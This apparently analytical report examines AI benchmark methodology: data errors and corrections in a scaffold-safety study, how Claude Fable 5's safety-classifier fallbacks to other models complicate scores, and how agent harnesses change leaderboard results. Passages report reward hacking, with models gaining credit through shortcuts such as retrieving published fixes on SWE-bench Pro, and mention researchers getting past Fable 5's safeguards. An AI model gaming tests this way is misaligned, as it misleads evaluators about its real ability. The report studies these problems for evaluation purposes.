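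### From 62,808 answers to 60,112

The main experiment collected 62,808 answers, and Gringras excluded 2,696 of them, or 4.3%.

| Reason for exclusion | Answers |
|---|---|
| A different model produced the answer | 2,000 |
| The answer was empty | 625 |
| The stored prompt belonged to another item | 66 |
| The judging model could not score the answer | 5 |
| **Total excluded** | **2,696** |

The last category could have been much larger, because the judging model initially failed on 1,001 answers. Gringras sent them through the same judge again, and it scored 996. To check that the judge's scoring had not drifted, Gringras also had it repeat 10,870 earlier judgments, and 98.3% matched.

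Of the 625 empty answers, 519 had reached the output token limit. The registered plan allowed 1,024 tokens for direct calls and 2,048 for scaffolded ones, but a configuration error set the limit at 1,024 for both. Gringras lists this error among the departures from the plan but does not estimate how much it changed the scores.

The analysis also treated these answers unevenly. It dropped an item if the limit cut the model off before it wrote anything visible, but counted the item as unsafe if the model had written half a sentence without a readable choice. Empty answers made up only 1% of the total, so they can't have moved the overall averages much, but they could matter more for particular models. Apart from Gemini, the combination of model and configuration with the most exclusions lost 151 of its 2,617 answers, or almost 6%.

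The provider also affected Gemini 3 Pro. Its multiple-choice answers were unreadable 3.0% of the time through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to other companies, and 0.6% of the time through each of two Google services. Long answers were most common through OpenRouter on BBQ with ReAct, where 38 of 335 final calls used at least 1,000 tokens. Gemini's apparent loss under ReAct disappears when the analysis drops unreadable answers, so it may be due more to the token limit or the provider than to the scaffold.

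The most damaging error was the 2,000 sycophancy answers that came from the wrong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The February post, published before the correction, reported that Gemini resisted the user's opinion 6.0% of the time, the lowest rate of the six models. Removing those answers raises the average resistance rate in direct calls from 29.2% to 33.8%.

The correction also weakens the finding that all three scaffolds reduce sycophancy. In February, they appeared to reduce it by 2.1 to 2.5 points on average. In October, the critic's average gain was still 2.1 points, but the gains from ReAct and map-reduce were less than half a point and not statistically significant. Most of those two scaffolds' earlier gains must have come from the older Gemini.

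Gringras does not explain how the substitution was discovered. Reanalyzing the scores could not have revealed it, because an answer from the wrong model still gets a valid mark. A harness can catch it by saving the model name that the provider returns with each answer and comparing it with the name requested. Similarly, comparing each stored prompt with its item number would find errors like the 66 mismatched prompts, all from GPT-5.2's sycophancy run.

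### What changed between February and October

Gringras published the first version of the paper on 23 February 2026. By 1 October several of its main claims had changed.

| Result | February | October | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of map-reduce | −7.3 pp | −7.3 pp | No change |
| Open-ended minus multiple-choice score on BBQ | +16.2 pp | +4.8 pp | None |
| Status of the format study | Confirmatory | Exploratory | Gringras designed it after seeing the scaffold results |
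| Share of the map-reduce loss due to answer format | 40–89% | No estimate | The test of restored options also changed the prompts in other ways |
| Generalizability coefficient | 0.000 | 0.251 | Excluded answers |

The finding of a loss under map-reduce still holds because the loss is large, appears in four of the six models and comes mostly from BBQ and TruthfulQA, which the wrong-model error did not affect. In February, Gringras attributed part of the loss to answer format and part to "genuine alignment effects", but wrote in the October version that the data cannot support such a division.

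The October paper calls the format study exploratory because the idea for it came from the earlier results. This is more accurate than the post's label, "separately pre-registered confirmatory experiment". Gringras did fix the design before collecting the data, which limits the scope for choosing a convenient analysis afterwards. The paper does not explain why the February version used the word "confirmatory".

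The exclusions changed the generalizability coefficient, which measures how well an overall safety score can separate models. The October analysis still gives 0.00 when run on the data from before the exclusions. The estimated variance between models' true scores in that data was slightly below zero. A variance cannot be negative, so the analysis set the estimate to zero, which made the coefficient zero.

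The wrong Gemini model probably contributed to this. In an earlier version of the paper, Gemini came second on BBQ and last on sycophancy, and reversals of that kind push the coefficient towards zero. The last-place result came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the post's claim that safety rankings "reverse completely" between benchmarks rested partly on a comparison of two different models. The practical advice has not changed, because the confidence interval was very wide both times.

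The change on BBQ is the most puzzling, but it can be traced from the published figures to the ambiguous multiple-choice items. The open-ended score stayed at 99.2%, while the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3%, meaning a net 68 more of the 600 answers were marked safe. Accuracy stayed at 91.1% on the items whose passages contained the answer, but rose from about 76% to 97% on the ambiguous ones.

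The most likely explanation is that the original scorer failed to recognise some correct choices of the uncertain answer, though Gringras does not confirm this. In the main experiment, the models got about 97% of ambiguous BBQ items right in direct calls, so a figure of 76% for similar questions in the same format should have looked odd.

The February post had reported reassuring results from 18 tests designed to expose a false result in the format study. Fifteen passed, three partly passed and none failed, but the tests did not catch the problem with BBQ. The scoring tests mostly checked whether open-ended answers were marked too leniently, while the figure that later changed was the multiple-choice score.

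The October paper no longer gives a total of passes and failures. It describes five of the six scoring tests as audits by an unblinded Opus 4.6 agent, with no independent human check. It also reports finding no timestamped evidence that Gringras had set the criteria before anyone looked at the samples.

Readers can follow some of these corrections more easily than others. The October paper lists nine departures from the registered plan, including several that Gringras later resolved, and explains the switch from keywords to a judging model. For BBQ, readers have to compare the two versions to notice that 68 marks changed.

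## Safety fallbacks in Claude Fable 5 and the benchmarks that ran into them

Gringras's experiment got 2,000 answers from the wrong Gemini model by accident, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, is designed to let another model answer some requests. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to a small group of vetted partners, but its safeguards stop it from answering many requests about cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects. A less capable model, at launch Claude Opus 4.8, can answer those requests instead. Anyone who benchmarked Fable 5 therefore had to decide whether to count the other model's answers.

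### How the safeguards handled a flagged request

Separate AI systems called classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's launch post said they cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (attempts to extract Fable 5's abilities to train a competing model). Anthropic had tuned the classifiers to be cautious, so they would also catch some harmless requests. On average, they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

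What happened next depended on how the user reached the model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on both models. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, Opus 4.8 answered and the user saw a notice. The API, the interface that programs use, returned a refusal unless the developer had enabled a fallback. Some other Anthropic products switched models automatically and recorded the switch as an event in the session.

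Most evaluators used the API, but some ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Claude Code recorded the switch to a fallback model in a separate log event rather than in the answer's text. Evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had produced the answer.

The API kept better records, but a harness could still misread them. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for developers, explains that a refusal arrives with status code 200, which normally means success. A harness that looks only for error codes would log the refusal as an answer, and the scorer would probably mark it wrong. Developers also had to request the fallback in every call, so a harness could easily include the request in the first attempt and leave it out of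 a retry.

With the fallback enabled, the response includes the name of the model that answered and usually marks the switch. But after one switch, later turns can go straight to Opus 4.8 with no marker, so Bricken and colleagues recommend checking the usage record, which lists the models involved in each turn. If a classifier interrupts an answer mid-stream, Opus 4.8 continues from Fable 5's text, so the final answer contains text from both models. If Opus 4.8 is overloaded, the API returns a refusal, so the same question could get an answer one day and a refusal another, even with identical settings.

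### How evaluators scored flagged items

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, enabled the fallback and counted Opus 4.8's answers towards Fable 5's score. Fable 5 came first on the firm's Intelligence Index, a composite of 10 tests, with 64.9 points, almost 5 more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the highest-scoring model from another company. The fallback took over in about 8% of tasks, most of them science questions. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, the rate was only 2%.

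Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. It scored 53%, more than 7 points above Opus 4.8. If Artificial Analysis had counted the flagged questions as failures, Fable 5 would have scored between 44% and 53%, depending on how many of them Opus 4.8 answered correctly. If Opus 4.8 answered them at its usual success rate, Fable 5 would have scored about 49%, still the highest. At the bottom of the range, it could have lost its lead.

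Vals AI, another testing firm, published scores both with the fallback enabled and with refusals counted as failures. The firm explains in *Claude Fable 5* that it enabled the fallback because the API refused so many requests, especially about biology and cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the firm's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On the science test GPQA Diamond, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

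So Opus 4.8 had supplied about two fifths of the correct answers credited to Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond. The lower score is still a poor measure of how much science Fable 5 knows, because Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, which has the same weights, scored 94.1% on the same test without the safeguards.

Agents' Last Exam tests agents on long professional tasks. The RDI research centre at UC Berkeley co-leads it, with funding from Snorkel AI among others. Its evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and that Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. They also compared the models on only the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of these, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. On all tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.0% with Opus 4.8's contributions included, and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%.

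Using the same tasks for every model is much fairer than dropping flagged items for Fable 5 alone, but the result applies only to work that the classifiers allow. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Fable 5 passed 17.6% of the diverted tasks, so if 35% of tasks had been diverted, its overall pass rate would have been 21.0%. The reported 22.0% implies that the diverted share was closer to 15%. The evaluators may have used different definitions of a refused task for the two figures.

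The software company Tessl compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 everyday agent tasks that both completed. Fable 5 led by 92.9 to 92.0. Tessl excluded 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished, and said so beside the result. If those refusals had counted as zeros, Fable 5's average would have been 90.3. Opus 4.8 would then have led unless it averaged below about 32 on those tasks, which is unlikely given its average of 92 on the rest.

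The share of flagged requests depends heavily on the tasks, even within one subject. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, but Endor Labs, a security company, ran Fable 5 on 200 security-related coding tasks and saw no content-policy blocks. Endor Labs used Claude Code, where a flagged request normally leads to a switch rather than a refusal, so its result is strong evidence that Fable 5 itself answered everything only if there were also no switches in the logs.

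ARC-AGI, a well-known set of reasoning tests, has no score for Fable 5 from that period. Anthropic keeps all prompts and outputs from models of this class for 30 days, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, did not want Anthropic to keep its private questions. The foundation declined to run its verified evaluation but offered to publish results if it could test Fable 5 without handing over the questions.

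### What the safeguards cost on one benchmark

Unlike most outside evaluators, Anthropic could run the same model with and without the safeguards. It did so on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks in a command-line environment, using the same harness and effort setting each time. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, Opus 4.8 took over the rest of the task after a safety refusal.

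If those trials had counted as failures, Fable 5 would have scored at most 79.1%, below both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored between 81% and 83.4%, depending on the harness and who ran the test.

If the diverted trials had been a random fifth of the total, and Opus 4.8 had performed as well on them as it usually does, Fable 5 would have scored about 86.9%. Its actual score was 2.6 points lower. The flagged tasks may have been harder than average, or Opus 4.8 may have done worse when taking over half-finished work. With five attempts at each of only 89 tasks, chance could also explain much of the gap.

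Anthropic published no separate ProgramBench score for Fable 5 because the cyber classifiers block the benchmark's core task, which is to rebuild a program from its compiled form. A score with fallback would have almost entirely reflected Opus 4.8's performance.

### One model compared with two

One objection to blended scores is that Fable 5's score includes answers from a second model, while each rival is scored only on its own. If the aim is to rank models, Opus 4.8's correct answers shouldn't count toward Fable 5's total, and GPQA Diamond shows that there can be many of them.

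The reply is that an index such as Artificial Analysis's rates services, and a customer who uses Fable 5 with fallback also receives and pays for Opus 4.8's answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* supports part of this reply by noting that a score without the classifiers describes a version of Fable 5 that the public cannot use. It adds that a score with the classifiers can go out of date whenever Anthropic retunes them.

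Describing the fallback as "help from a second model" is slightly misleading. Switching to Opus 4.8 raises Fable 5's score compared with a refusal, but lowers it compared with Mythos 5, which answers for itself. On Terminal-Bench, the blended score of 84.3% is higher than what Fable 5 achieved without help and lower than what the underlying model could achieve.

The reply also has to specify the service. Anthropic's apps used the fallback by default, but API customers got a refusal unless they had chosen otherwise. For a developer who never enabled the fallback, Vals AI's 55.56% on GPQA Diamond was the more realistic figure. A comparison of services is fair if every product runs in its normal configuration, or if every company can use the same kind of fallback.

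Each way of counting flagged items answers a different question.

| Treatment of flagged items | Question answered | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Count the substitute's answers | How well does the product work with fallback on? | Vals AI, GPQA Diamond: 93.18% |
| Count them as failures | How well does it work with fallback off? | Vals AI, GPQA Diamond: 55.56% |
| Drop them for every model | How do models compare on tasks the safeguards allow? | Agents' Last Exam: Fable 5 22.8%, GPT-5.5 23.8% |
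| Run the model without safeguards | What can the underlying model do? | Anthropic, GPQA Diamond: 94.1% for Mythos 5 |

The distinction matters most for dangerous capabilities. For its launch post, Anthropic ran cyber evaluations with Fable 5 set to block flagged requests, and Fable 5 made no progress on the tasks. That is good evidence that the classifiers recognised those tasks, though the tests included no attempts to evade the classifiers. A customer could still get help, because with fallback on, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Mythos 5's scores are the relevant ones for the risk of stolen weights.

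### The safeguard that users could not see

Unlike Fable 5's other safeguards at launch, the one covering frontier language model development reduced the model's own performance without telling the user. Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 could help other developers build systems with similar risks but weaker protections. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the original announcement, which estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

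Researchers and developers objected. *Claude Fable 5's Silent Safeguards*, on the website ModemGuides, reports that Anthropic promised on the evening of 10 June to make the safeguard visible and apologised the next morning. The system card's changelog for 11 June confirms the new policy, under which flagged requests go to an Opus model, as they do for cybersecurity and biology. The announcement quoted by thezvi indicates that the change would roll out that week and that API fallback for these requests would follow a few days later. Some users may therefore have had the old safeguard after 11 June, the date of the revised document.

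This safeguard was a bigger problem for evaluators than a fallback. No second model answered, so evaluators could not have detected it by checking the name of the served model. It affected only a small share of traffic, but a benchmark made up of AI research tasks could have triggered it far more often than ordinary use did. Evaluators use such benchmarks to judge whether AI could speed up its own development. Anthropic based its assessment of that risk on Mythos 5, but an outsider who tested Fable 5 in its first days could have underestimated the model.

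### Suspension and return

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic warned that this classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

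Mercor, a company that runs the APEX benchmarks, tested Fable 5 before and after the suspension. Its *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a score of 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, about 10 points lower than in June. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks in diagnosing faults from production-style data, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On tasks in connecting systems, it fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%. The score on a separate test of professional services work barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%.

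Mercor attributes the loss to the new classifier, which sent blocked prompts to Opus 4.8. This explanation is convincing because the drop was concentrated in the kind of work Anthropic had warned about. Counting the diverted tasks and reporting Opus 4.8's results on them would test it directly. Fable 5 still ranked first after the drop, 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8.

A reader who saw only "Claude Fable 5" on a leaderboard could not tell whether the score came from June or July. Evaluators therefore need to publish the test date with the model's name and repeat the test after a major change to the safeguards.

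Later changes in Fable 5's scores don't all have the same cause. Artificial Analysis gave it 64.9 points in June on an index of ten tests. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article about the later Claude Opus 5, lists it at 60 on a version with nine tests. By September its score was 62, but Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had also gained exactly 2 points since that article, which suggests that the index had changed again. We can't tell from these figures whether Fable 5 became better or worse.

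### Newer models and classifiers

At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests for Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 instead. It updated the biology classifier on 6 August, and its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* now describes the affected requests as a large fraction of "dual-use" biology, such as virology, toxicology and drug design. Flagged biology requests now usually go to Opus 5, while offensive cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. A single benchmark score for Fable 5 can therefore include answers from three models.

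The same arrangement applies to Claude Fable 5.1, which evaluators tested on 1 September. Artificial Analysis gave it 66 points with fallback, and the substitute models produced about 4% of its output tokens. The June figure of 8% was a share of tasks, so the two figures don't show that fallbacks halved. When a substitute takes over late in a long task, the whole task counts as one with fallback, but the substitute may write only a small part of the output. Anthropic's figure of less than 5% is a third measure, the share of sessions.

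Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate Fable 5.1's Terminal-Bench 2.1 score under all three rules. Of 267 task attempts, 23 used a fallback. The score was 85.02% with those attempts counted normally and 79.03% with all of them counted as failures. These percentages correspond to 227 and 211 successes, so 16 of the 23 attempts succeeded. Dropping all 23 gives 211 out of 244, or 86.5%. The substitutes succeeded about 70% of the time, less often than Fable 5.1 did on the attempts it completed alone, but the sample is too small and too selective to show that they were worse at the same work.

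Biology remains difficult to test. LatchBio, which makes software for biological data, found that Fable 5.1 still refused many biological tasks, including harmless ones, and sometimes stopped in the middle of an analysis. In 40% of those cases, it had opened a file in a format used for biological data. If an evaluator drops such runs, the remaining sample over-represents tasks that are less likely to trigger a classifier, such as building data pipelines.

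Fallbacks have also spread beyond the Fable models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, both Opus 5 and the newer Opus 5.5 may pass risky cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 also passes some biology and AI development requests to Opus 5. Attempts to extract either model's internal reasoning are blocked, with no fallback to another model. API customers still have to enable fallbacks themselves.

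The harness can affect how often this happens. The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, web results and stored memories, so a harness that supplies more background material can trigger a switch that a simpler one would not. Anthropic also considers "account trust signals" for the Opus models, so two evaluators could run the same questions through the same harness on the same day and have different shares of their requests diverted.

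## Agent leaderboards and capability estimates under different harnesses

Even when one model does all the work, its score on a long task can depend heavily on the harness. Much of the evidence comes from leaderboards, where the same model often appears with several harnesses.

### The same model with different scaffolds

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. Shared software started the runs, logged every model call and tracked spending, but the researchers could change the agent scaffold. They often compared a scaffold designed for one benchmark with a "generalist" scaffold that works on many.

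The table shows some of their results on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing real software.

| Model | SWE-Agent | Generalist | Gap (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 42% | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 26% | 24 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 46% | 12% | 34 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 54% | 6% | 48 |
| o3, medium effort | 46% | 0% | 46 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 6% | −6 |

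HAL mostly ran each combination once. With 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could explain much of the gap between scaffolds for Opus, but not for o4-mini. The scaffold also affected the ranking. Opus and o4-mini tied when both used SWE-Agent, but Opus was 36 points ahead when both used the generalist scaffold.

The specialised scaffold did not always produce the higher score. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56.4% with the generalist scaffold and 37.0% with a dedicated research agent. Claude Opus 4 scored 30.3% with the generalist scaffold and 57.6% with the research agent. Someone who tested both models with only one of these scaffolds would have found Claude 3.7 Sonnet ahead by about 26 points or Claude Opus 4 ahead by about 21, depending on the scaffold.

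Some of these gaps may come from software faults. In logs from three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents had met a crashed browser, a missing file or a similar barrier in roughly 40% of failed tasks, though the agents might have failed even without it. They also found that one scaffold in a benchmark's official code contaminated the results because it contained examples from the test itself. They discarded their runs with that scaffold, which had cost about $1,000.

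Epoch AI found smaller but still large scaffold differences on SWE-bench Verified, up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 11% for GPT-5. Differences of a few points need more caution, because scores can vary that much between runs of the same model and scaffold. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, draws on 60,000 runs on the same benchmark with three models and two scaffolds. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked.

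### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares an agent's action count with a human baseline. The ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's private games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to how the harness handled the model's memory. After each action, the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises the history. On the public games, the score rose from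 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the leaderboard suggested, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found an even larger effect. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize compares the standard harness with a "Provider Adapter", which keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

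| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on Astra's score of 99.9%. ARC Prize published that score and a score of 62.7% on launch day, and said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The usual comparison of the two scores mixes two levels of reasoning effort as well as two harnesses. At the same level of effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 to 81 points. Changing the level of effort changes the score by up to 45 points with one harness and by about 3 with the other.

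ARC Prize's *Results* lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per entry. GPT-5.6's 7.78% comes from the standard harness, and GPT-6's 99.95% comes from the adapter. Changing the model under the standard harness accounts for about 55 of the 92 points between them, and then changing the harness accounts for the other 37. The split would probably be different if the harness were changed first, since the two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by only 25 points on the public games.

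*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (thezvi, 2026) quotes ARC Prize figures showing that, by November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 has 97.72% in the results table, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (thezvi, 2026) gives its score on the standard harness as 79%. Fable 5.2 therefore leads by almost 9 points on the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads by about 2 points in the table.

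It is also unclear how neutral the standard harness was. ARC Prize defends it as a fair way to compare models without provider-specific settings. The news site The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize called the models through an older type of interface that lacked features available for Claude. If so, the models were tested under different conditions even though ARC Prize ran the same code for all of them.

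### Budgets and time horizons

A limited token budget, like a poor memory, can make an agent seem less capable than it is. On UK AISI's cyber range, ten times the tokens raised performance by up to 59%. Where evaluators can measure success over repeated attempts, OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. If an attempt costs $20 and works 5% of the time, a success costs $400 on average. An attacker might be willing to pay that, even though a 5% success rate looks reassuring.

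METR's estimates show two other ways in which the measuring procedure can change a result. METR reports a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR ran each model around eight times per task and fitted a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

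P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h*, the probability is 50%.

When METR retested models after moving to new software, it also expanded its set of tasks. The new estimates are comparable with each other, but a difference between a model's old and new estimates could come from the software, the tasks or both.

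METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, where a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the intended work. Rescoring the same answers without counting these as successes reduced the estimate to about 6 hours. If β were 1, a model with a 6-hour horizon would succeed on 32% of 13-hour tasks, instead of the 50% implied by the first estimate.

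A model that succeeds through a shortcut might also have succeeded without it, so counting the run as a failure can underestimate the model's ability. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used an AI auditor to examine Claude Opus 4.8's results on SWE-bench Pro, a test of longer software tasks. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the published fix. Counting those runs as failures would cut the score from 87.1% to 32.2%. When Cursor reran the test with the project's history sealed and internet access restricted, Opus scored 73.0%. Assuming the restrictions closed off the shortcuts, Opus could apparently solve most of the disqualified tasks without them. METR's 6-hour estimate may similarly be too low if METR counted disqualified runs as failures. Rerunning the test with the shortcut blocked gives a better estimate than rescoring the original runs.

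### The Binding Constraint Thesis

Zhang and colleagues generalize from observations like these in their Binding Constraint Thesis. It holds that for similarly capable models on long tasks, the choice of harness often affects scores at least as much as the choice of model.

Zhang and colleagues base their theoretical argument on control engineering, where a controller steers a process by reacting to feedback. If *s* is the full state of a task, the model receives only *c*(*s*), the part that the harness puts in its context, so it cannot remember or correct anything that the harness leaves out. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol could not build on reasoning that the standard harness had deleted. Zhang and colleagues also define measures of how well a harness keeps a run on course, but they did not estimate them in their experiment, so the theory explains how a harness could matter but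 does not predict how much.

To measure the effect, they write *B*(*M*, *H*) for the score of model *M* with harness *H*. Harness variance, HV, is the variance of a model's scores across harnesses. Model variance, MV, is the variance of scores across models that share a harness. In a complete grid, the total variance splits into three parts:

Var(*B*) = variance of the model averages + variance of the harness averages + interaction

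The interaction is the part that remains because some harnesses suit some models better than others. It is what allows a ranking to reverse.

Zhang and colleagues ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice with each of three harnesses. The minimal harness kept the whole history and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved one compressed the history, simplified the tools and made up to three attempts. The full one added checks after each step and could return to an earlier state.

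| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The average HV was 18.48 squared percentage points and the average MV was 2.37, a ratio of 7.8. Both averages include the interaction between harness and model. When the interaction is separated out, the harness accounts for 88% of the variance between the nine cells, the model for 3% and the interaction for 9%.

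This is good evidence that a harness can matter more than a model, but the ratio depends largely on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. They picked models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6) and made the harnesses differ in about twenty settings. A comparison of three very different models in three similar harnesses could have produced the opposite result.

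The same problem affects the thesis. It covers only "comparable" models, and if comparable means similar scores, model variance is small by definition. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a better definition and that leaderboard scores depend on harnesses. In their defence, buyers and researchers often have to choose between models with similar scores.

The claim about rankings is weaker still. Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses and found six reversals in nine comparisons. Three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts. The two runs of each model-harness combination never differed by more than one point, which is surprisingly little variation for 100 tasks, given that Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation above 1.5 points on the benchmark. More runs would show whether the reversals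 are real.

### What leaderboards add to the thesis

Zhang and colleagues also cite a SWE-bench Pro leaderboard on which the top six models were within 4.9 points of each other when they used the same scaffold. Moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that scaffold to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points. The 4.9-point spread would be larger across a wider selection of models, and Claude Code is a product that Anthropic develops for its own models.

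These harness comparisons are observational, since different teams built the harnesses and spent different amounts of effort on them. There is probably also a selection effect, because people are more likely to publish a comparison when the new harness does much better. The benchmark also has problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

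In one example, a search tool added 2.1 to 2.2 points and reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Rerunning the test could easily produce a change of that size.

They also overstate HAL's results when they describe its scaffold gaps on the 50 software tasks as much larger than the spread between models under either scaffold. In the published results, models ranged from 0% to 54% with SWE-Agent and from 0% to 46% with the generalist scaffold, while the largest scaffold gap was 48 points. HAL tested 12 model settings with both scaffolds. Across those 24 scores, which cover a wider range of models, the scaffold and the model explain about equal shares of the variance, at 42% and 41%. The remaining 17% is their interaction, which here also includes noise.

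A newer comparison supports the narrower version of the thesis. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, found that moving the model HY4 from one harness to another raised its score by 11.0 points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 15.4). Switching models under a fixed harness changed the score by 5.1 points in one comparison and 6.0 in another. Some of HY4's gain came from avoiding timeouts, but the gap was still 8.6 points when runs that timed out were excluded. Here too, the result depends on which models and harnesses the researchers compared.

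### Why 88% and 0.5% are compatible

Gringras found that the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in safety results, compared with the 88% in Zhang and colleagues' grid. Most of the difference disappears when both figures use the same kind of variance.

The 88% is a share of the variance between average scores, whereas Gringras's 0.5% is a share of the variance between individual answers, each of which is either safe or unsafe. Individual answers vary widely because some items are easy, others are hard, and chance plays a part. Averaging over many items removes most of that variation, so the harness accounts for a much larger share of what remains.

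Zhang and colleagues' results can also be expressed as a share of the variance between individual results. Their three harnesses averaged 53.2%, 58.0% and 63.2%, and the variance of these averages is about 0.0017. For results that are either 0 or 1, with an overall success rate *p* of 58.1%, the total variance is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.243. The harness therefore explains about 0.7% of the variance between individual results. The same calculation with Gringras's four average safety rates gives 0.4%, close to the published 0.5%. A ten-point gain from a better harness can therefore account for 88% of the variance on one scale and less than 1% on the other.

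*DeltaScience* used a scale in between, averaging results for each combination of task and configuration (a model with its harness). The configuration explained 15.9% of the variance and the task explained 52.3%. The remaining 31.8% combines noise with the tendency of different configurations to do well on different tasks. The 0.3% reported in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which was for the success or failure of individual runs, is also compatible with a difference of several points between harnesses.

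The 0.5% also leaves out interactions, such as map-reduce's opposite effects on different models. In Gringras's experiment, the scaffolds' average effects account for only about half of the variation associated with scaffolds, based on the average change for each model and scaffold, and interactions account for the rest. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, average effects account for about 90% of the variation associated with harnesses, because every model improved with each better harness.

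Task length may matter as well. An agent that needs 50 steps and cannot recover from an error would finish 60.5% of its tasks if each step succeeds 99% of the time, but only 36.4% at 98%. A harness that raises the success rate of each step from 98% to 99% would therefore add 24 points on these tasks and one point on single-step questions. Most of Gringras's ReAct records contained only one call, so such effects had little chance to build up.

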